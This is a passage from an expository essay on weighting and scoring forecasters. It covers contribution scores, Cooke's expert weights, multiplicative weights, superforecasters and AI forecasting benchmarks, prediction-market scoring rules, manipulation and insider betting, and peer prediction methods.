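| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 30% | 0.49 | +0.13 |
| 50% | 35% | 0.42 | +0.06 |
| 10% | 55% | 0.20 | −0.16 |

If this were the whole record, the first person would get about two-thirds of the weight on the next question, the second one-third, and the last none.

A little algebra shows what the method rewards. In a crowd of *N* people, suppose one person says *x*, the others average *m*, and the outcome is *y*, which is 1 or 0. The person's contribution is:

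(2/*N*)(*x* − *m*)(*y* − *m*) − (*x* − *m*)²/*N*²

The first part is positive when the person differs from the others in the direction of the truth. Someone who repeats the others' average gets zero, so the method counts only disagreements, as Scott Alexander proposed. The second part penalizes people for going too far, but the penalty is tiny in a large crowd. If 99 people average 50% and the hundredth believes the chance is 60%, that person maximizes their expected contribution by saying 100%. Contribution is therefore not a proper scoring rule, and it is safest to use it on forecasts that people made for some other reason.

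Budescu and Chen tested the method on 1,233 people forecasting nearly 200 events. It beat both the plain average and weights based on each person's accuracy. They found the same with professional economists' forecasts for the European Central Bank. The method did better because it identified people who consistently outperformed the crowd.

### Cooke's weights for expert panels

A panel on volcanic eruptions or nuclear safety may have only ten members, none of whom has ever made a scored forecast. In 1991, the mathematician Roger Cooke published a way to create a record for them in an afternoon:

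1. Ask each expert ten or more questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. For each quantity, the expert gives three numbers: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one that it has a 50% chance of falling below, and one that it has a 95% chance of falling below.
2. These numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Calculate the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these targets by at least as much. This is the expert's statistical accuracy.
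3. Measure how narrow the expert's ranges are compared with the full spread of plausible answers. This is the expert's information score.
4. Multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight, and give no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff. Choose the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score.

Suppose one expert's ranges contain 0, 5, 4 and 1 of ten true values. A perfectly calibrated expert would do at least that badly 68% of the time. A second expert's counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten values fell outside ranges that should have held nine. A perfectly calibrated expert would do at least that badly about 0.2% of the time. Even if the second expert's information score were three times the first's, the second expert would get less than 1% of the first one's weight.

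Choosing the cutoff to fit the known answers makes the method look better than it is. Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies in 2017, and performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them when tested on the questions used to set the weights. When they set the weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, performance weights still had the higher product of statistical accuracy and information in 26 studies.

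How good that result is depends on how much the user values narrow ranges. On the held-back questions, performance weights gave about twice as much information as equal weights, but only about three-quarters of the statistical accuracy. An official deciding whether to evacuate a town might prefer the wider ranges from equal weights.

### Updating the weights after every question

The multiplicative weights algorithm needs no record to start. It gives every source an equal weight, then adjusts the weights after each result. In the version suited to logarithmic scores, the compiler multiplies each source's weight by the probability the source gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

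Here are two sources over three questions:

| First source | Second source | Weights before | Combined forecast | Did it happen? | Weights after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 20% | 50% and 50% | 40% | Yes | 75% and 25% |
| 30% | 10% | 75% and 25% | 25% | No | 70% and 30% |
| 80% | 50% | 70% and 30% | 71% | Yes | 79% and 21% |

After the first question, the weights become 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, which rescale to 75% and 25%. The second source regains some weight on the next question because it was more confident that the event wouldn't happen.

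The algorithm guarantees that the combined forecast's total logarithmic score never falls more than ln 2, or 0.69, behind the better source's, however many questions there are. In the example, the product of the probabilities given to the three outcomes is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336 for the first source, 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.090 for the second, and 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.71 = 0.213 for the combined forecast. The combined product is exactly the average of the other two. This holds for any forecasts and any outcomes, so the combined product is always at least half the better source's. Taking logarithms turns that factor of two into the ln 2 limit.

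With *N* sources, the limit is ln *N*. A compiler who starts with a thousand sources and no idea which is best will finish at most 6.9 points behind the best of them. Over 500 questions, that is at most 0.014 points per question. The guarantee holds even if the questions are related and good sources get worse.

For other penalties between 0 and 1, the compiler multiplies each weight by *e* to the power of −*η* times the source's penalty, where *η* sets how fast the weights change. Over *T* questions, the combined forecast's total penalty exceeds the best source's by at most (ln *N*)/*η* + *ηT*/8. With the best choice of *η*, this bound is √(*T* ln *N*/2). For ten sources, the bound averages 0.11 per question over 100 questions and 0.011 over 10,000.

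The guarantee is limited because it only compares the combination with the best single source. The plain average often beats every source in it, and when it does, an algorithm that gradually moves all the weight to one source will do worse than equal weights. The compiler can fix this by adding the plain average as an extra source, so the result never falls far behind it. A source that gives 0% to something that then happens also loses its weight permanently, unless the compiler uses a version of the algorithm that keeps a minimum weight for every source. That minimum also helps new sources.

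### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Economists have repeatedly found that a simple average of forecasts does as well as more complex ways of combining them, a result they call the forecast combination puzzle. Much of the explanation is that good weights improve accuracy only a little, while bad weights reduce it a lot.

Suppose two sources estimate a candidate's share of the vote. The first is typically off by 10 points and the second by 12, and their errors are independent. The ideal weights, 59% and 41%, are inversely proportional to the squares of those errors and give a combined error of 7.7 points. Equal weights give 7.8, so knowing exactly how good each source is would reduce the compiler's error by about a tenth of a point.

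In practice the compiler has to estimate the weights. With ten past questions, the estimated weight for the better source would fall between 28% and 84% in 95% of cases. At 28%, the combined error is 9.1 points, and at 84% it is 8.6. The compiler would need about 30 past questions just to match equal weights on average, and each additional source adds another weight that could be wrong.

Averaging sources helps less when they share errors. If ten sources are each typically off by 10 points and their errors are independent, their average is typically off by only 3.2. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, because they read the same polls or trust the same theory, the average is off by 7.4. A thousand such sources would still be off by 7.1. No set of weights can remove an error that all the sources share, but adding a source that doesn't share it can help, even if that source is less accurate.

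When errors overlap heavily, the ideal weights also become very sensitive to the exact correlation. If the two sources in the first example have a correlation of 0.8, the better one should get 92% of the weight. At 0.9, it should get 129% and the other should get minus 29%. A compiler with a few dozen past questions can't tell a correlation of 0.8 from one of 0.9.

### When performance weights win

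If the second source were typically off by 20 points instead of 12, equal weights would give an error of 11.2, worse than using the first source alone. The ideal weights would give 8.9, and a handful of past questions would be enough to estimate weights that do better than equal ones. Performance weights therefore suit open crowds, where some people are much better than others and most have answered plenty of questions. Goldstein, McAfee and Suri point out in *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* that it's hard to beat the whole crowd where luck matters more than skill, as in picking stocks.

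The Good Judgment Project was an open crowd with long records, and it used steep weights. Among ordinary forecasters in teams, the most accurate person got about 16 times the weight of the median person. The project also used only the most recent forecasts, and it pushed the combined forecast away from 50%. The formula for this last step is:

adjusted forecast = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

With *a* at 1.5, the setting for ordinary teams, a combined forecast of 70% becomes 78%. This adjustment helps because each person is cautious from knowing only part of the evidence. If several people reach 70% for different reasons, their combined evidence may justify a higher forecast.

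All these steps together improved the ordinary teams' Brier score from 0.228 to 0.203, so the weights account for only part of the improvement. A plain average of superforecasters scored 0.166, so choosing the right people and weighting them equally did more than carefully weighting a larger crowd. Even two of the ten superforecaster teams, with fewer than 30 people between them, beat all 430 ordinary team members.

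A compiler with a dozen resolved questions per source should probably start with equal weights and drop only sources that are clearly bad. As the records grow, shrunken scores can justify less equal weights.

### Questions about the distant future

Accurate forecasts about next year may not show whose forecasts about 2100 to trust. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The median superforecaster gave human extinction by 2100 a 1% chance, while the median specialist gave it 6%. The people with the best short-term records didn't lean towards either side, so those records gave no reason to give one side more weight.

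By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the correlations between accuracy on these questions and estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. Weighting people by their short-term accuracy would therefore have barely changed the estimates of those risks.

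Short-term accuracy may still be a useful guide to long-term accuracy, since nobody knows yet which long-run forecasts are right and a record of 38 questions is noisy. Tetlock's political experts who were better calibrated on short-term questions tended to be better calibrated on longer-term ones too, with a correlation of 0.53, though even the longer-term questions resolved long before 2100.

Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, but they made different mistakes. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, while specialists assigned 24.6%. For instance, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Specialists were further off on green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen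 made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with $4.50 from superforecasters and an actual cost of $7.50.

AI specialists may deserve more weight on AI risk, but the four AI results are closer to one test than four because they all reflect the same surprise, that AI improved faster than almost everyone expected.

Combining forecasts helped far more than choosing between groups. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, while the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations. Individual participants didn't beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030.

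### AI forecasters

AI systems have quickly become about as good as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about politics, economics and world events. In October 2025, the best model on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and the leading systems, from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, where superforecasters had held a clear lead in April.

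Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical estimate of how they would do on later questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the result. But the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Metaculus avoids the problem by having people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, which is effectively a tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, so some people are still exceptional. The tournament also shows that weighting a very uneven crowd equally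 can hurt accuracy, since a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes two known weak spots in AI forecasting. Experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the economy. AI systems and superforecasters also both keep underestimating AI progress, so shifting weight between them won't correct that error. Alexander's list of failures includes a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of math problems, by the end of the year.

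Matching superforecasters is also different from beating the consensus. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the current market price before they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked 527 human and AI forecasters against that price and found that, after allowing for the number of tests, none had clearly beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

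Superforecasters may sometimes do better than the market when they work on their own questions. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives them an average Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for Polymarket's prices on the day before the election. But much of the lead came from giving Democrats better odds in states such as Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, all of which they won. Those forecasts could reflect one good judgment about the Democrats' strength that improved the superforecasters' score in several races.

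## Using prediction markets to set the weights

A compiler who sets weights by hand has to collect forecasts, score them and recalculate the weights after every result. In a prediction market, much of this happens automatically, because traders who are right when the price is wrong have more money for their next bet.

Suppose a contract costs 20 cents and pays $1 if an event happens. Someone who thinks the chance is 60% expects to make 40 cents per contract by buying, and someone who thinks it's 5% expects to make 15 cents per contract by selling. A trader who agrees with the price expects to make nothing, so only disagreement is rewarded, as Scott Alexander wanted. Traders also lose money when they're wrong. If the event happens, the buyer makes 80 cents and the seller loses 80.

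In an ordinary market, though, every buyer needs a seller, and on an obscure question there may not be one. Traders can win only each other's money, so anyone who suspects the other side knows more should stay out.

### Hanson's market scoring rule

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, described a market that avoids both problems. Anyone can replace the current probability with their own. When the answer is known, they receive the logarithmic score of their probability minus the score of the one they replaced, multiplied by a number *b* that the market's sponsor has chosen:

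payment = *b* × ln(new probability of what happened / old probability of what happened)

With *b* at 100, a trader who moves the price from 20% to 60% gains 100 × ln(0.6/0.2) = 110 if the event happens. If it doesn't, the trader loses 69, since 100 × ln(0.4/0.8) = −69. These payoffs are 100 times the relative logarithmic score, with the price just before the trade as the consensus. A trader who trades only once therefore does best by moving the price to the probability they believe.

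Most traders would see this as buying contracts from a computer program that raises its price with each sale. To move the price from 20% to 60%, a trader buys 179 contracts for $69, or about 39 cents each. If the event happens, the contracts pay $179, for a profit of $110.

If someone else then moves the price from 60% to 80% and the event happens, they gain 29. The two traders together gain 139, the same as one person would have earned by moving the price from 20% to 80%. However many people trade, the sponsor pays only for the overall move from the first price to the last. In a market that opens at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most 100 × ln 2, or 69.

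The sponsor's money lets traders with new information expect a profit even if nobody bets against them. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* argues that *b* should reflect how important the question is. A trader who correctly believes the probability is 60% when the price is 20% expects to earn 38 with *b* at 100, and 3,800 with *b* at 10,000. Raising *b* a hundredfold for a pandemic question has the same effect as counting that question a hundred times in a table of scores. The post adds that the sponsor might lower *b* once key information becomes public, to avoid paying for information it can get free.

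The logarithmic version also lets people bet on one thing given another. For example, an economist could bet that unemployment will rise if a certain party wins, and Hanson proves that this bet leaves the market's estimate of the party's chance of winning unchanged. The economist's record then reflects what they know about unemployment, not their view of the election.

The Good Judgment Project tested the design in its third season by randomly assigning more than 1,300 forecasters either to a market of Hanson's type or to one where people traded with each other. *Crowd Prediction Systems* found that Hanson's type was more accurate over 147 questions, particularly on questions that had few traders or had just opened.

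### Wealth as a track record

How much weight each trader gets depends on how much they bet. The Kelly rule is a formula for the stake that makes a trader's money grow fastest in the long run, if their beliefs are right. A buyer stakes this fraction of their wealth:

(belief − price) / (1 − price)

Someone betting against the event stakes (price − belief)/price.

Suppose two traders have $100 each. One believes an event has a 60% chance and the other believes 20%. At a price of 40 cents, the first stakes a third of their money, which buys 83 contracts. The second stakes half of theirs, which pays for the other side of the same 83 contracts at 60 cents. Supply matches demand, so the market price is 40 cents, or a 40% chance. If the event happens, the first trader ends up with $150 and the second with $50. If it doesn't, they end up with $67 and $133.

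*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves that when everybody bets this way, the price is the average of their beliefs weighted by their wealth. The first trader therefore has three times the second's influence after the event happens. If the first trader then gives the next event a 30% probability and the second gives it 10%, the price is 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 10% = 25%. The multiplicative weights algorithm gave the same weights and combined forecast, but in the market nobody has to calculate them.

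The market also follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Each trader's half of the money can be treated as a 50% chance that their probabilities are right. The first trader's probability for the event was 60% and the market's was 40%, so once the event happens, the chance that the first trader is right rises to 0.5 × 0.6/0.4 = 75%, which is also that trader's new share of the money.

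In a simulation, Beygelzimer and colleagues gave 100 traders random beliefs about how often an event would happen. After the event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, the richest traders were those who believed the chance was about two-thirds. The price followed the event's actual frequency, although no trader changed their beliefs.

Many gamblers stake only part of what the Kelly rule recommends, because staking the full amount causes large swings in their wealth. Someone who stakes a fifth of it bets exactly like a full Kelly bettor who gives their own view a weight of 20% and the market price a weight of 80%. This is Scott Sumner's formula for combining a personal view with the consensus, with *f* = 0.2. The market price then weights people by their wealth times the fraction of the Kelly amount they stake, so bolder traders have more influence even if their confidence is misplaced.

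The proofs assume that traders take the price as given and bet all their available wealth by the rule. Real traders bet for fun, spread their money over many contracts, pay fees and withdraw their winnings. Large traders move the price when they buy. Full Kelly bettors also ignore what they could learn from the price about other people's knowledge, which a sensible trader wouldn't do. So the Kelly market explains how wealth can act as a record better than it describes Polymarket.

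### How accurate the prices are

In 2026, Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University published a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* of about one million forecasts. These came from the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold (which uses play money), and from Metaculus, which is not a market. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the study's main finding, that events given a *p*% chance happened about *p*% of the time. This held across the platforms and many of the twelve subjects they covered.

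There were exceptions in some important areas. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that the platforms overestimated the chance of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chance of those involving elections. A trader could therefore build a good record by selling every contract on war, without knowing anything about any particular war. A compiler could check for this by scoring the trader against prices corrected for this bias.

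*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found another bias on Kalshi and Polymarket, whose political prices were often too close to 50%. If political events priced at 70% happen 78% of the time, anyone who says 78% will appear to be ahead of the consensus. The Good Judgment Project's formula for pushing forecasts away from 50% could correct this too, though the right correction varies with the subject and the time left before the outcome is known.

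Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects that good calibration isn't enough. He compares a market that gives every sports team a 50% chance of winning with one that is certain about every game and wrong about 1% of them. Splitting the Brier score into three parts shows how much more the second market knows:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

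Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, and discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. Because half of all teams win, uncertainty is 0.25. The first market has no calibration error and no discrimination, so it scores 0.25. The second has a calibration error of 0.0001 and discrimination of 0.2401, so it scores 0.01.

Decker compared real markets' Brier scores with those of outside forecasts. The markets did consistently better on everything except sports, where the outside forecasts were betting odds. On geopolitics, they beat Uppsala University's model of combat deaths. According to NEWSru.co.il, the Tel Aviv study found that prices were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life, and that most of the later improvement came from better discrimination.

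Company earnings can be used to compare prediction markets with professional analysts. In September 2025, Polymarket introduced contracts on whether companies would beat analysts' forecasts. Gomez-Cram reports that, a day before earnings were announced, the markets predicted 78% of outcomes correctly and analysts 62%. However, large US companies beat analysts' forecasts about three-quarters of the time, so always answering yes might do almost as well as the market. Before betting, traders could also read the analysts' forecasts, which set the threshold for each contract. The result suggests that markets add something to analysts' work, but it doesn't show that traders could replace analysts.

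### Markets compared with weighted polls

A compiler could instead ask people for probabilities and weight each person's answers by their record. In the Good Judgment Project's fourth season, weights and other adjustments improved the score of the ordinary teams' polls from 0.228 to 0.203 (lower is better). The ordinary forecasters' market scored 0.215, which is about half of that improvement, without anyone choosing a weight. However, the team members could talk to each other, while the traders worked alone.

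Among superforecasters, the market did no better than a plain average of their polls. That would be expected if they were about equally good, since giving wealthier traders more weight would then add little. However, they weren't randomly assigned, and most of the experienced ones chose to work in teams.

Earlier tests of markets in which people traded with each other found larger differences. According to *Crowd Prediction Systems*, these markets did worse than team polls when the answer was months away, but about equally well in the last few weeks. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* gives superforecasters a score of 0.102 on central bank decisions, against 0.126 for Polymarket. Good Judgment sells forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in this comparison, as it does in its others.

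A market's main advantage is that the organizer needn't know who is well informed. Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues (2022), in *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets*, looked for informed traders in an 18-month experiment on a market of Hanson's type. They reasoned that traders stop buying when the price reaches their own estimate, and that those with real information should push the price back if others later move it away. Trades by people who did this made prices better at separating events that happened from those that didn't, while larger trades by everyone else made prices worse, much as random bets would.

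Polls are better than markets if the compiler wants to use the weights elsewhere, because polls record what each person believes. A trader may stop buying at 40% because they think the event has a 40% chance of happening, or because they have run out of money. In four other sets of markets that Bossaerts and colleagues studied, traders moved prices only part of the way towards their beliefs because their budgets were tight.

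### Thin markets and manipulation

When a market has few traders, the last price may be days old or reflect one person's opinion. Hanson's rule always provides a current price, but if *b* is low, anyone can move it cheaply.

Heavy trading doesn't guarantee a good price either. After an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket's price for the World Health Organization declaring a hantavirus pandemic that year reached 19%, then fell to 5%, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*. Traders had by then exchanged about $14 million in shares. If the true chance was 1%, a 95-cent bet against a pandemic would have an expected profit of 4 cents, but the trader might have to wait until the end of the year to collect it. Few people would make that bet, so a price of 5% on a remote possibility can mean little more than "very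 unlikely". A compiler who takes the 5% literally will give too much credit to a source who says 1%.

Someone might also push the price to a false level on purpose, perhaps to make a candidate look popular. In a market with *b* at 100, suppose everyone knows the candidate's chance of winning is 20%, and a manipulator moves the price from 20% to 60%. The manipulator loses 33 on average, and whoever moves the price back expects to gain 33. Manipulation therefore attracts people to correct it, as long as they notice it and have money to trade. If a misleading headline is worth more than 33 to the manipulator, they may keep pushing the price back up.

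A trader can also bluff for profit. Suppose the price is 40% and the trader believes 60%. An honest trade has an expected profit of 8. But the trader could first push the price down to 20%. If others mistake this for news and take it to 10%, the trader can then move it up to 60%, for a combined expected profit of 45. If others correct the price to 40% instead, the first trade has an expected loss of 30. A compiler who scored only the second trade would give the trader too much credit for buying at 10%, so it's important to score all of a trader's bets on a question together.

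Changing the outcome may be the easiest way to be right. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) lists manipulated temperature readings and threats to journalists among the recent scandals around Polymarket and Kalshi. Someone who tampers with a thermometer can have a perfect record in weather markets. Disputes about what happened create another opportunity for manipulation, because token holders can vote on them on Polymarket.

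### Money from elsewhere

A trader's wealth is a good record of their forecasting only if they earned it by forecasting. In the Kelly market, a trader's starting share of the wealth works like a prior probability that they're right. If one trader starts with a thousand times as much money as another, the poorer trader has to outscore the richer one by a total of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, before they have equal influence. With an advantage of 0.11 per question, like that of the overconfident source discussed earlier, this would take about 63 questions.

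Decker tested how much unearned money affects prediction market prices. Suppose two Polymarket traders take opposite sides of an election that the market prices at 50%. One also bets on New York's weather and the other on basketball. The winner will probably bet some of the money on their other interest, so the election result sends extra cash into weather or basketball contracts for reasons unrelated to either. Across many such windfalls, the extra money didn't change prices in the short run, so it didn't change their accuracy.

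If the price were an average of traders' opinions weighted by wealth, a lucky winner should have pulled it towards their own. Presumably this didn't happen because other traders bet against them. That's reassuring for anyone relying on the price of a busy contract, but it also means that account size may be a poor measure of influence. Decker adds that the prospect of a bigger market could still improve accuracy over time by making research more worthwhile.

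Even money won by good forecasting can be a misleading guide to a trader's skill on a new subject. But with a single account balance, someone who made a lot of money forecasting basketball can bet heavily on a war. In Bossaerts and colleagues' experiment, the trader who most often looked informed did so in 64 markets but not in 42 others. The topics ranged from geopolitics to disease, and being informed about one seemed to reveal little about whether a trader was informed about another. In markets on whether scientific studies would replicate, however, the traders were all experts in the field, and treating someone who looked informed on one study as informed on the rest helped pick out useful trades.

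The Good Judgment Project solved part of the problem by giving every trader $10,000 in play money, so a large balance could come only from trading. Servan-Schreiber, who has worked on prediction markets for 25 years, argues that they don't need real stakes to be accurate. The project's market fits that view, since it was about as accurate as weighted polls. For real-money markets, a compiler can give every account the same imaginary starting sum in each subject and recalculate how that sum would have grown.

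### Does an insider deserve credit?

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Prosecutors allege that Gannon Van Dyke, a soldier who helped plan and carry out the raid, had bet on it. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit* gives their account:

- **December 8, 2025:** Around this date, Van Dyke began working on the operation and had access to classified information about it.
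- **December 26:** He opened a Polymarket account. From the next day he made about 13 bets, all that events such as Maduro's removal or a US invasion would happen by certain dates. He staked about $33,034.
- **January 3:** He made a profit of about $409,881 and withdrew most of the proceeds the same day.
- **January 6:** He asked Polymarket to delete the account.

Polymarket said it had found the trader and alerted the Justice Department (Fortune, 2026). The charges became public in April, along with a complaint from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), its first over insider trading in event contracts (Axios, *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid*, 2026). Van Dyke pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer says the bets broke no law. Whether the contracts legally count as swaps, a type of financial contract the CFTC regulates, was left for the trial (Tupikova, *Van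 Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*, 2026). Opening statements were due on December 8 (Fisher, *Opening statements in trial of soldier who allegedly bet*, 2026).

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for people who want accurate prices. That's probably true of a single contract, but how much the price improves depends on how far the insider moves it. By the prosecutors' figures, Van Dyke staked only about 7 cents for every dollar he collected, so the contracts must have stayed cheap while he was buying. People watching the price learned little of what he allegedly knew. Insiders have good reason to buy quietly, because a jump in the price would make their next purchase more expensive, and in this case might also have warned Maduro. If outsiders expect to be betting against soldiers, they may also stop trading,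 which would make prices less accurate on questions without insiders.

Even without knowing about the raid, a careful compiler would have given this record little weight, because all 13 bets depended on one operation. If the compiler had counted the four kinds of contract as separate events, the randomization test used on Polymarket accounts would still have classed the account as lucky, since at least one in 16 random versions (about 6%) would have done as well. Insiders who bet on many unrelated events would be harder to spot.

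If the allegations are true, anyone who knew what he was working on in December 2025 should have believed him over the market price on whether US forces were about to enter Venezuela. But his success would reflect what he had access to, so he would deserve similar weight only on other operations he knew about, and no more weight than a stranger on an election.

A record built on private information can still be evidence of judgment. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren had data on ulcers that other doctors lacked, because they chose to study a bacterium that most specialists ignored. A trader who pays for their own opinion poll also knows something others don't, and can do the same at the next election. The compiler should ask how the source got the information and whether they could do it again. If a good record on Polymarket consists of a few bets from a new account, all placed shortly before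 a secret decision, it is safest to leave it out.

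## Scoring sources when the truth cannot be checked

A prediction market can't pay its traders until someone knows what happened. For many important claims, nobody will know for decades, if ever. A forecast of human extinction by 2100 won't resolve in time to help anyone decide whom to trust this year. A claim that an earlier lockdown would have saved 20,000 lives will never resolve, because the earlier lockdown didn't happen.

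*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes other cases. The quality of a product has no official answer, and only the owners know how often it breaks down. Sometimes a source can bring about the outcome, as when an admissions committee member's bad rating of an applicant works as a veto.

In all these cases, a compiler can still compare a source's answer with other people's. But paying sources to agree with each other would encourage them to repeat the consensus, so researchers have looked for less direct comparisons.

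### Peer prediction

Peer prediction is a family of methods that score an answer by how well it helps predict other people's answers. Miller and his coauthors introduced it with an example in which a new product is equally likely to be good or poor. Each buyer has either a good or a bad experience with it. The chance of a good experience is 85% if the product is good and 45% if it's poor.

Clara buys the product and has a bad experience. The chance that the product is good falls from 50% to 21%, so the chance that the next buyer has a good experience is 0.21 × 85% + 0.79 × 45% = 54%. If Clara had had a good experience, the chance for the next buyer would have been 71%.

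In peer prediction, the organizer turns Clara's report into a forecast of the next buyer's report and pays her the logarithmic score of that forecast. If the organizer paid her for agreeing with the next buyer, she would lie and say "good", because the next buyer will probably have a good experience even though hers was bad.

| Clara's report | Forecast that the next buyer says "good" | Score if they do | Score if they don't | Clara's expected score |
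| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Bad" (true) | 54% | −0.62 | −0.78 | −0.69 |
| "Good" (false) | 71% | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.75 |

Clara does best by telling the truth. The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, so her expected score is highest when the organizer's forecast matches what she believes about the next buyer, and only an honest report achieves that. She doesn't have to calculate anything herself. The difference of 0.06 is small, but the organizer can multiply all the scores by 100 to give her a stronger reason to be honest.

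This works only if the organizer knows all the probabilities and the next buyer is honest too. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by being the only one to change strategy.

### When everyone gives the same empty answer

Unfortunately, there are other equilibria. Suppose every buyer says "good" without trying the product. The organizer always forecasts a 71% chance that the next buyer will say "good", the next buyer always does, and everyone scores −0.34, which is better than the honest buyers' average of −0.63. A buyer who says "bad" instead scores −0.62, so nobody has a reason to switch.

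Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve this. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof for two people answering one yes-or-no question. If the organizer asks only for their answers and honesty is an equilibrium, there is always a better-paying equilibrium in which the answers carry no information. Experimental results differ on how often people find it. Shnayder and colleagues consider the evidence that it matters compelling, but they also cite a study in which it caused no trouble. Participants in that study had many possible answers, which made it harder for them to settle on one.

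Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a way around the problem by giving people several tasks. Suppose two people rate products as good or bad:

1. Add a point if they agree on a product they both rated.
2. Take one person's rating of a second product and the other person's rating of a third. Subtract a point if they match.

The raters don't know which products the organizer will use for which step. If both always say "good", they gain a point and lose a point every time, so they score zero. With the probabilities from Clara's example, honest raters' ratings match 62.5% of the time for the same product and 54.5% of the time for different products, so they average 0.08 points. If one rater is honest and the other always says "good", their ratings match equally often in both steps, and they average zero.

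For this kind of yes-or-no task, Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that no equilibrium pays better than careful, honest work. If each task also has some chance, however small, of going to a trustworthy rater, careful, honest work is essentially the only equilibrium, even if the organizer doesn't know who the trustworthy raters are.

With more than two possible answers, raters can sometimes score higher under this rule by misreporting their judgments. Suppose they grade essays from one to five. A rater who thinks an essay deserves a one knows that a colleague may well give it a two. If both agree to say "one" whenever they think an essay deserves a one or a two, they will match more often on the same essay, and gain more from that than they lose from extra matches between different essays.

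Shnayder and colleagues' solution, called correlated agreement, gives a point for any pair of grades that occur together more often than they would by chance. Grades of one and two would count as a match, but one and five wouldn't. The raters then gain nothing by merging grades. The organizer only needs to know which pairs tend to go together, not their exact probabilities, and can estimate this from the grades if there are enough essays. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) describes a version that needs only two people and two tasks.

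The problem is common in practice. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students in 17 online courses gave each other. They found that Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule was safe for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of the questions with more than three.

None of these methods can distinguish between reasons for agreement. If essay graders all judge by length, their grades will match on the same essay and differ between essays, so the graders will score well without reading the essays. Sources who all repeat the same newspaper would do well for the same reason. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) recommend checking a random sample of answers against a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, and paying everyone a fixed amount for the rest. They show that this scheme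 gives stronger incentives than many peer prediction methods while needing fewer checks. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as too wasteful on a large scale, but they are probably practical for a compiler with a few dozen sources.

### The Bayesian truth serum

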